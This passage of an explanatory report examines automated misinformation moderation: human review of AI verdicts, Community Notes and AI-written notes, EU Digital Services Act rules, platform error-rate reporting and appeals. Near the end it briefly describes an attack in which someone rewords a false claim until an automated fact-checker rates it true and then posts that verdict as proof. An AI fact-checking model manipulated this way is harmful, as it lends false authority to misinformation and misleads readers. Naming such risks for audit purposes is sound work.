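| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review can't do this and will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

A moderator with a few seconds for each post may be like the people judging hotel reviews, especially if the model can search the web and the moderator has no time to. A fact-checker who spends an afternoon on a claim is more like the people identifying birds. Human review could therefore improve a platform's decisions or make them worse, depending on who the reviewer is and how long they have.

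Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. But the results are close to those of the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

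In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Most moderation queues work the same way. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task, but other differences between the experiments could explain this.

### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

Experiments on misinformation suggest that ordinary readers usually can't correct an AI's mistakes. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge health headlines that were hard to assess without specialist knowledge. On most headlines, people working alone were right only 50% to 60% of the time. In the main experiments, participants also saw the verdicts of earlier participants and of a supposed expert, and some saw an AI's verdict too.

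When the AI was always right, it helped people recognise false headlines and made them less willing to share them. In another experiment, one AI was right 80% of the time and another 55%. Participants couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong, so the AIs' mistakes misled them. The AI also seemed to influence people more than an expert did.

A persuasive explanation can make this worse. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on an LLM's explanations when the model was wrong. Explanations based closely on the evidence may be safer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the AI picked out relevant parts of its sources and explained how they supported its verdict. People who saw these explanations didn't follow wrong advice more often than those who saw none, perhaps because they could spot a mismatch between the source and the verdict. The paper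 warns that an explanation could still mislead people by quoting evidence selectively.

All these participants were members of the public. There is less evidence about professional moderators, and most of it concerns content such as hate speech. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions and their judgements came to match the software's closely. It also cites findings that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention. But Wojtczak and colleagues cite a study in which people moderated content more accurately with an LLM's help. These findings are compatible because a reviewer who copies a good model will become more accurate while correcting very few of its mistakes.

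A platform could reduce automation bias by asking reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the software's score. It could also show them counterarguments from the software. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote corrective notes, received supportive, neutral or argumentative AI feedback, and then revised the notes. Among those who engaged with the feedback, argumentative feedback was the most likely to improve the note. But many people may ignore such feedback, especially moderators with long queues.

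### Passing uncertain cases to people

Many proposals have the software decide the easy cases and send the rest to people. With the thresholds used earlier for the baking soda post, this works as follows:

1. **Score.** The classifier scores each post.
2. **Uncertain band.** Posts that score between 0.70 and 0.95 go to a person, and the software decides the rest.
3. **Queue.** The platform puts the uncertain posts in order, perhaps by how fast they are spreading, and reviewers work through them.
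4. **Feedback.** The company adds the reviewers' verdicts to its training data, so that the next version of the classifier does better on similar posts.

Platforms already combine automated sorting with human review for other kinds of content. *HateBuffer* (2025) reports that YouTube and Spotify sort comments into published, held for review and likely spam. It also reports that in 2024 X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech and sent nearly all the others to human reviewers.

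The weakness of this system is that reviewers never see the posts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose a classifier would be wrong about 300 of 10,000 posts, and 200 of those 300 score within the uncertain band. Perfect reviewers would correct all 200, but the other 100 mistakes would remain. A wider band would catch more of them, but it would also lengthen the review queue.

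The feedback step doesn't correct these mistakes either, because reviewers label only posts the classifier is uncertain about. If the classifier always gives a particular joke a score of 0.98, no reviewer corrects the score unless someone appeals. And if reviewers tend to accept the classifier's suggestions, its mistakes enter the training data labelled as human judgements.

Confident mistakes are most likely on questions that depend on context. In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, the models' confidence was a much better guide to their accuracy on questions about a post's content (a correlation of 0.72) than on questions about intent, where the correlation wasn't statistically significant and confidence may have been no guide at all. Newer models may be better at estimating their own uncertainty.

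A model could easily score the doctor's post at 0.97 because the baking soda claim she quotes to warn her patients is false, and the platform would then remove the post without review.

Platforms could instead choose cases for human review by type, whatever their score. Martel, the misinformation researcher whom Glauser interviewed, suggests that AI systems send human fact-checkers breaking news and claims that the systems can't easily verify. This should work fairly well for breaking news, since software can check whether reliable reports exist yet. It is harder for jokes and quotations, because the software must first recognise them.

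### What each kind of review can catch

Reviewing posts before acting, auditing a sample and hearing appeals each reveal different mistakes:

| | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | Misinformation let through |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Can clear them before any harm | Finds none, because reviewers see only flagged posts |
| Sampled audit | Estimates how many there are, but corrects only those in the sample | Does the same, if the sample includes unflagged posts |
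| Appeal | Can restore them afterwards, if the user objects | Finds none |

In the earlier example of 100 invented posts, the classifier wrongly flagged four acceptable posts and missed two false ones. Reviewers who checked all 12 flagged posts before the platform acted could clear the four. If the platform relied on appeals instead, it would restore only those whose authors noticed and complained. Neither method would reveal the two missed posts, because reviewers wouldn't see them and nobody appeals against a decision to leave their own post up. User reports might reveal them, but only if a reader already suspected they were false.

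An audit that included the 88 unflagged posts could find misinformation the classifier missed, but its results would depend on how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta reported in 2026 that the share of Instagram views of nudity and sexual content appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected their labelling. If such changes can raise a measurement of nudity by about half, they could alter a measurement of misinformation even more, since people disagree more often about what counts as misinformation.

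A company that wants to correct both kinds of mistake therefore needs more than one kind of review. Appeals help people whose posts the platform has wrongly restricted, and audits show whether the classifier is missing too many false posts. Reviewing posts before acting on them is best kept for cases where a wrong action would do lasting damage, because false posts can spread while they wait for review.

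### What fact-checkers want from software

Professional fact-checkers mostly want help with the work before and after the verdict. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from Slovakia, Czechia and Poland, then surveyed 24 from 20 European countries, for *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022). "Autonomation" is Toyota's term for machines that people don't have to watch constantly but can correct quickly.

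The survey asked how often fact-checkers did each task and how difficult they found it. Hrckova and colleagues multiplied the two median answers to rank the tasks by how much they needed automating. The most pressing problems were in monitoring the internet for false claims and in finding evidence. Fact-checkers wanted:

- early warnings about posts, so that they could act before a claim went viral
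- a way to search existing fact-checks, including those in other languages
- help finding official documents and statistics, and searchable transcripts of videos
- a tool to find other versions of a claim they had already checked.

One fact-checker said that finding copies of false content on Facebook took about half the team's time. Eastern Europeans had a greater need to search other countries' fact-checks, partly because false claims often reached them from Western Europe.

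The interviewees didn't ask for software that decides whether a claim is true. They enjoyed reaching verdicts and didn't see it as a problem. They have an interest in keeping the most skilled part of their job, and both the interviews and the survey took place before ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed. But the division of work they describe is similar to the kind that did better in Vaccaro and colleagues' update. The software searches, which it does faster than people, and the reviewer judges the documents it finds, with no machine verdict to copy.

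### Community Notes as review by a crowd

Community Notes on X gives the final judgement to volunteers instead of professionals. The method for finding agreement between raters who usually disagree, called a bridging algorithm, tries to explain each rating like this:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X, this viewpoint corresponds closely to political ideology. X publishes a note when the note's helpfulness term is high enough.

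Suppose the baseline is 0.5, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and all are equally lenient. Ninety left-leaning raters give a note 1 ("helpful") and ten right-leaning raters give it 0. Giving the note a viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating, so its helpfulness score is zero despite 90% approval. If 80% of each side gave another note 1 and the rest gave it 0, viewpoint would explain nothing and the note's helpfulness score would be 0.3. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, which puts late notes at a disadvantage.

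Medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Volunteers also tend to check the accounts that classifiers would monitor under the third position. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022) found in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* that volunteers mostly chose posts by influential users during the system's trial phase, whereas professional fact-checkers often chose posts by less influential ones.

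As already described, most notes appear late or not at all. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the longer a post had been up before someone wrote a note, the longer the note took to be accepted and the less likely it was to be accepted. *Beyond the Crowd* reports that 87.9% of health notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a small fraction of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from being published.

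The system also can't publicly clear a true post. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but *Fact-check?* (2026) points out that X never displays these notes, however people rate them. If a classifier wrongly labelled a post as false, volunteers could agree that it was accurate, but other readers would see no sign of this under the post.

### Meta's switch to notes

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would replace fact-checkers with community notes in the United States, according to the Oversight Board. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a system much like X's, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Notes must include a source, and contributors have to rate ten notes before their ratings count. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach. A post's author who objects to a note can ask for different contributors to review it, and the note stays visible in the meantime.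 Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It won't publish notes there or end its fact-checking programme until it is confident that the system works. Meta said that over 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes in the United States, and that over 200 million people there saw one in July. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is about 0.036 published notes per contributor. Most people who join a volunteer project do little, so the low ratio doesn't prove the system is failing. But Meta's figures don't show how many false posts get a note, or how quickly.

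Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for notes on Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its system is newer than X's.

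Both can be true if volunteers and fact-checkers choose different posts. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Indicator she worries that the most important claims, especially polarising ones, go without notes. A bridging algorithm makes this likely, because people on opposite sides are least likely to agree about notes on polarising claims.

### Notes written by AI and rated by people

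X has tried to get more notes by letting AI write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and LLMs write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Under this arrangement an AI can't label anything by itself, so if raters reject a bad note it writes, the post has no note.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched for evidence and wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI's notes on average, and politically moderate raters scored them about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was larger for health claims and conspiracy theories than for most other subjects, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

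X published 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. In a recalculation using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

By June 2026, AI was writing most of the published Community Notes on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe X's own AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes that raters accepted while using 22% of all ratings. The number of accepted notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. Of the posts with an accepted note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from humans. The human-only notes were often on subjects that changed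 fast or needed more nuance. The researchers all work for SpaceXAI, which runs the system, but X publishes the underlying data.

Speed has improved less than volume. AI writers receive posts in feeds of different sizes, and which feeds a post enters depends on how many users have questioned it. Miller and colleagues report that the typical post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. Raters still had to reach a verdict after that.

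Both studies measured success by raters' approval, which can differ from accuracy. X's writer uses models trained to predict which notes people will find helpful, and it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. This saves volunteers' time but favours persuasive notes. If raters are as bad at noticing an AI's mistakes as the participants in Lu and colleagues' experiments, some convincing but wrong notes will get through. Raters can at least check a note's sources, and a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree with each other.

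A few people now have a lot of influence over what the crowd sees. Indicator reported in 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing half of X's notes, and that the languages and topics they covered reflected how their operators had set them up. Volunteers may also leave. Glauser cites research showing that the number of notes people submitted fell substantially around the time X launched its Grok chatbot for answering questions under posts, though the timing doesn't prove Grok was the cause.

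The shortage of people is worst in smaller languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, found that raters accepted 10.9% of notes in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.8% in Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no accepted notes. An AI could write notes in many of these languages, but X would still need enough speakers with different views to rate them.

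## Who sets the rules and who answers for mistakes

Even a classifier that made no technical mistakes would apply somebody's definition of "false". Companies, governments, professional fact-checkers or users could supply that definition, and some people who oppose automated action mainly object to whoever would be in charge of it.

Companies currently set most of the rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced the companies' own terms rather than the law. The best argument for this is that platforms have different rules, so one company's mistake about a disputed claim affects only its own users, who can go elsewhere. But a company answers mainly to its owners and can change its rules quickly. In January 2025 Meta lifted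 restrictions on subjects such as immigration when it also dropped American fact-checkers, and its Oversight Board later had to ask it to assess the effect on human rights, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Oversight Board Is Worried Meta’s New Policies Will Harm Human Rights*.

Platforms' decisions may also become more alike if they all use the same few LLMs. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the models censored criticism of governments that restrict free expression. The board tested what the models write, so its results don't show whether the models would wrongly remove such criticism from a platform. A company should check for that before using one as a moderator.

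A government has a better claim to authority, at least in a democracy, because voters can remove it, courts can hear both sides, and its rules apply to every platform. But many disputed claims are about the government itself. A ministry that could define falsehood during a war or a pandemic would be judging its own critics. A narrow law, such as one against giving voters the wrong polling date, is easier to defend because a court can check the date.

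Fact-checkers publish their reasons and correct their mistakes, as PolitiFact did over the lab-leak claim. They also know more about checking claims than a legislator or a platform's lawyer. But nobody elected them, they choose which claims to check, and many depend on money from the platforms they would be helping to police.

No single organisation decides which Community Notes appear. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so it is harder to dismiss as partisan. But in an advisory opinion of March 2026, the Oversight Board warned that notes could contribute to real harm in repressive states, conflicts, high-risk elections and countries with large disinformation networks. It pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, and it has urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checkers. In September, the Board was still waiting for Meta's criteria for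 choosing suitable countries.

Companies, fact-checkers, users and lawmakers should share responsibility for moderation. A company can write and publish the rules, fact-checkers and users can supply evidence about particular claims, and the law can require the company to explain its decisions and hear complaints. EU law works roughly like this.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online platforms in the EU since February 2024, with exemptions for small firms. It doesn't define misinformation or make it illegal. A platform can restrict a false post that breaks another law or the platform's own terms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to areas such as elections and public health, which often means dealing with misinformation. Many of them have signed a voluntary code on disinformation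 that is now part of the DSA's framework. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes their first reports since that change.

Four articles matter most for automation:

- **Article 17** makes a platform tell users why it has restricted their content or account, and whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision.
- **Article 15** makes it publish regular reports, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated systems.
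- **Article 20** gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone.
- **Article 21** lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

Suppose software removes the doctor's post warning patients about baking soda. The platform must tell her which rule she broke and that software made the decision. If she complains, a person must be involved in answering her, and if the platform still refuses to restore the post, she can go to an outside body or to court. None of the four articles requires a person to review a post before software removes it.

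The DSA therefore permits the automated first decisions that supporters of the first position want, and requires a person only if the user complains. It doesn't specify how closely that person must look. A reviewer who spends a few seconds approving an LLM's suggested reply might count as supervising it, although reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. The DSA also covers demotion, so European users should find out about demotions that a platform could keep secret elsewhere.

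The EU doesn't appear to have changed any of these four articles in 2026. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists data, cookies, cybersecurity and the AI Act among the subjects of the Commission's main plan to simplify digital law, but not content moderation. However, the Commission is now evaluating the DSA. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that in early December the Commission asked for evidence on topics including complaint handling and outside dispute settlement. The Commission is also revising its election guidelines to cover generative AI.

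### Error rates that platforms report

In early 2026, platforms published their first reports using a common EU template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The figures cover automated moderation of all rule-breaking content and don't separate out misinformation. The last column, which isn't in the reports, gives the share of a test collection that would have to be rule-breaking for the other three figures to be consistent.

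| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
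| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

This example uses TikTok's figures to work out the last column. With 93.8% recall, the software catches 938 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts and misses 62. With 97.6% precision, it wrongly flags about 23 acceptable posts, which brings the total to 85 errors for every 1,000 rule-breaking posts. An accuracy of 91.8% means 82 errors for every 1,000 posts of any kind. Both error rates can be correct only if about 96% of the posts broke the rules.

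If TikTok did test its software on a collection like that, its precision is unremarkable, because a program that flagged every post would have had 96% precision. Facebook's figures imply a collection in which almost everything was acceptable, which is much closer to ordinary use. Facebook's software missed nearly half the rule-breaking content and still had 100% accuracy after rounding. TikTok's much higher recall may reflect a different test rather than better software.

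Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. The first two imply an error rate of at most about 11%, but the accuracy figure implies 16%. The company may have averaged results from different countries or systems. YouTube's recall figure, taken literally, means that its software missed 998 of every 1,000 rule-breaking items, so YouTube probably measured recall unusually.

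The DSA requires the largest platforms to break these figures down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages, but X covered only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of LinkedIn's reporting. Country figures are a poor substitute because a Belgian average, for example, could hide a fault that affected only posts in Dutch. Even full compliance would leave out Tamil, Amharic and most other languages used on these platforms.

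### How many decisions are automated

The Commission counted 43% of recent decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated, but platforms don't agree on what to record or what "automated" means. In the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated in the database while reporting very high levels of full automation elsewhere.

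X's records are the least useful. According to Trujillo and colleagues, X entered only decisions about illegal content, and marked nearly all of them as made without automation and on the day the post appeared, which they call implausible. In its transparency report, X counted another 20.9 million actions it took on its own initiative under its own terms, but it entered none of them in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content but recorded only about 170,000.

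The European Commission designed the common template partly to help people find mismatches like these, and it has done so. But the 43% figure depends heavily on how a few large companies fill in a form. A company could lower it by relabelling its decisions, without having more people review posts.

### How many decisions people get reversed

From when the DSA's rules began to apply until early 2026, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

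The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre is one of the certified bodies, and it made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Never received the content, so decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

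The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including default decisions would raise the rate to 88%, but that figure would mainly measure how often platforms failed to send the content. Most of the missing content concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied this content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Misinformation cases turned out differently from the rest. Users in the EU can also dispute a platform's decision to leave up a post they have reported. The centre reviewed 310 such disputes about misinformation and disagreed with the platform in 96 of them, or 31%, compared with 70% for hate speech. It also reviewed 12 removals for misinformation and seems to have agreed with the platform every time.

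The centre judges misinformation decisions against the platform's own policies. If those policies allow a false claim about taxes, the centre will agree with a decision to leave it up. A company can therefore do better on this measure by banning fewer kinds of misinformation. Twelve removals are also far too few to support a general conclusion, and the results don't show which of the original decisions were made by software.

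The reversal rates are not error rates, because people choose which decisions to dispute. The rate is probably higher for outside bodies partly because only determined users take their disputes that far.

Platforms don't always carry out the centre's decisions. In March 2026 International Media Support complained about a TikTok video with a false AI-generated voiceover on footage of a newsreader talking about Russian missiles. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. The centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in hate speech cases from three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. A decision took 65 days on average, which is too slow for a post about an election next week.

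### The United States and Britain

American law leaves most decisions about moderation to companies. The First Amendment restricts the government rather than private platforms, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed as protected expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over decisions to take posts down. No general federal law requires platforms to explain automated removals, publish their error rates or hear appeals. Labels are legally riskier than removals because a platform that calls a post false is making a statement of its own.

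Since 2025 the federal government has openly opposed misinformation moderation. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The next month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship". In July 2026, according to Calvert, it proposed a policy statement about companies that train LLMs to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. The proposal concerns chatbots, but a company that lets an LLM label posts as false might worry about a similar accusation. Trump has also repeatedly attacked the DSA, according to European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*.

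This pressure gives companies a reason to moderate less, but it doesn't give users new rights. A user in Ohio whose accurate post is wrongly removed still has only the appeal the company chooses to offer, while a user in Spain can complain to a person and then to an outside body.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. It imposes no general duty to act on false statements that are legal, because the government dropped plans to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults before the act passed. The act also made it an offence to send a message knowing it to be false and intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Software would struggle to detect this offence because a post's text rarely shows what its author knew or intended.

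The illegal content duties in Britain's Online Safety Act have been in force since March 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, has been introducing others in stages. In July 2025 a parliamentary committee complained that the act did too little about misinformation. A year later Britain was considering new rules for "trustworthy" sources, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). If such rules required officials to decide which sources qualify, the state would come closer to judging truth than it does under the current act.

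### Advice from the Oversight Board and the EFF

For Meta's users outside the EU, the Oversight Board is the nearest thing to a court. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts but not its wider recommendations. By the Board's own count in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, cautiously welcomed Meta's March 2026 plan for LLM moderation. They thought it could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but worried about how it would handle sarcasm, coded language and fast-moving crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

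The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a public consultation that the board opened on 1 October. The board asked how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how to limit bias and invented facts, how well the models handle neglected languages and video, what to tell users, and how to test and audit the systems. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its forthcoming report could contain evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. In its submission, CyberWell (2026), a group that works against online antisemitism, complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. Facebook's cross-check programme had the same problem, and an LLM wouldn't solve it if the company still exempted those accounts.

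The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published stricter advice in July. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations. Six are mainly for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them
- tell people when and how automation is used
- audit systems regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages and conflict zones
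- let users appeal and explain the context, with a human moderator deciding promptly
- assess and publish the effects of moderation on human rights
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards.

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate platforms' technical choices in order to favor or suppress particular speech. For example, a law that fined a platform for every false post still up after an hour would in effect require automation, because no company could hire enough people to comply.

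It isn't entirely clear whether the EFF would ever accept automated removal without review. Its first recommendation suggests it wouldn't, but the EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, standards drawn up by civil society groups. These allow companies to remove content automatically, with or without human review, when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the process. The principles don't define that threshold, so a company could claim to meet it unless it had to publish evidence that others could check.

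### What each remedy would fix

Publishing error rates by language would reveal unequal treatment that an average can hide. York and McSherry cite documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, which showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. But the published rates would be only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. York and McSherry also cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few people who spoke those languages.

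A useful report would give precision and recall for misinformation separately from those for other rule-breaking, along with the share of test posts that were false, who labelled them and when. The share matters most, because readers need it to judge whether 97% precision is impressive. Publishing these details would not restore any posts, but it would show a company's customers and regulators what to investigate.

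Independent auditors could check whether the company's figures are true. They can ask for things outsiders never see, such as thresholds, reviewers' instructions and posts the software let through, and look for faults that ordinary tests miss. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, list 32 risks, including one in which someone keeps rewording a false claim until the system rates it true, then posts that verdict as proof. An auditor could try this in an afternoon. Another risk on the list is that companies overstate the quality of their systems as they compete.

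The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, reports that results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. An audit of legal compliance may establish only that a company published an error rate, not that it measured the rate sensibly. To test a misinformation classifier, auditors would need fact-checkers to label a fresh sample of posts in each language without seeing how the classifier had labelled them.

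Researchers with access to platform data could find problems that neither the company nor its auditor had thought to look for, and they don't depend on the company for payment. The EU's database isn't enough for this, because it describes decisions but doesn't include the posts. A researcher can see that TikTok removed a video automatically but can't judge whether the video was false. Access to posts that stayed up matters even more, because they include the misinformation that classifiers missed.

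Platforms have resisted giving this access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the DSA's transparency rules, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X has since changed its arrangements, but some questions remain open, judging by the title of a July 2026 analysis on Tech Policy Press' *Content Moderation* page.

Notice and appeal are the only remedies here that can restore a particular person's post. They work best against mistakes that do little harm in the first few days, such as the removal of an old video about nutrition. They would work better if platforms sent dispute bodies the content those bodies request and reported which of their decisions had been carried out. A platform could also search for similar cases whenever a user wins an appeal. If the software removed the doctor's post because it misclassified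 a quotation as a claim, it has probably removed other doctors' posts for the same reason, and most of those doctors won't have appealed.
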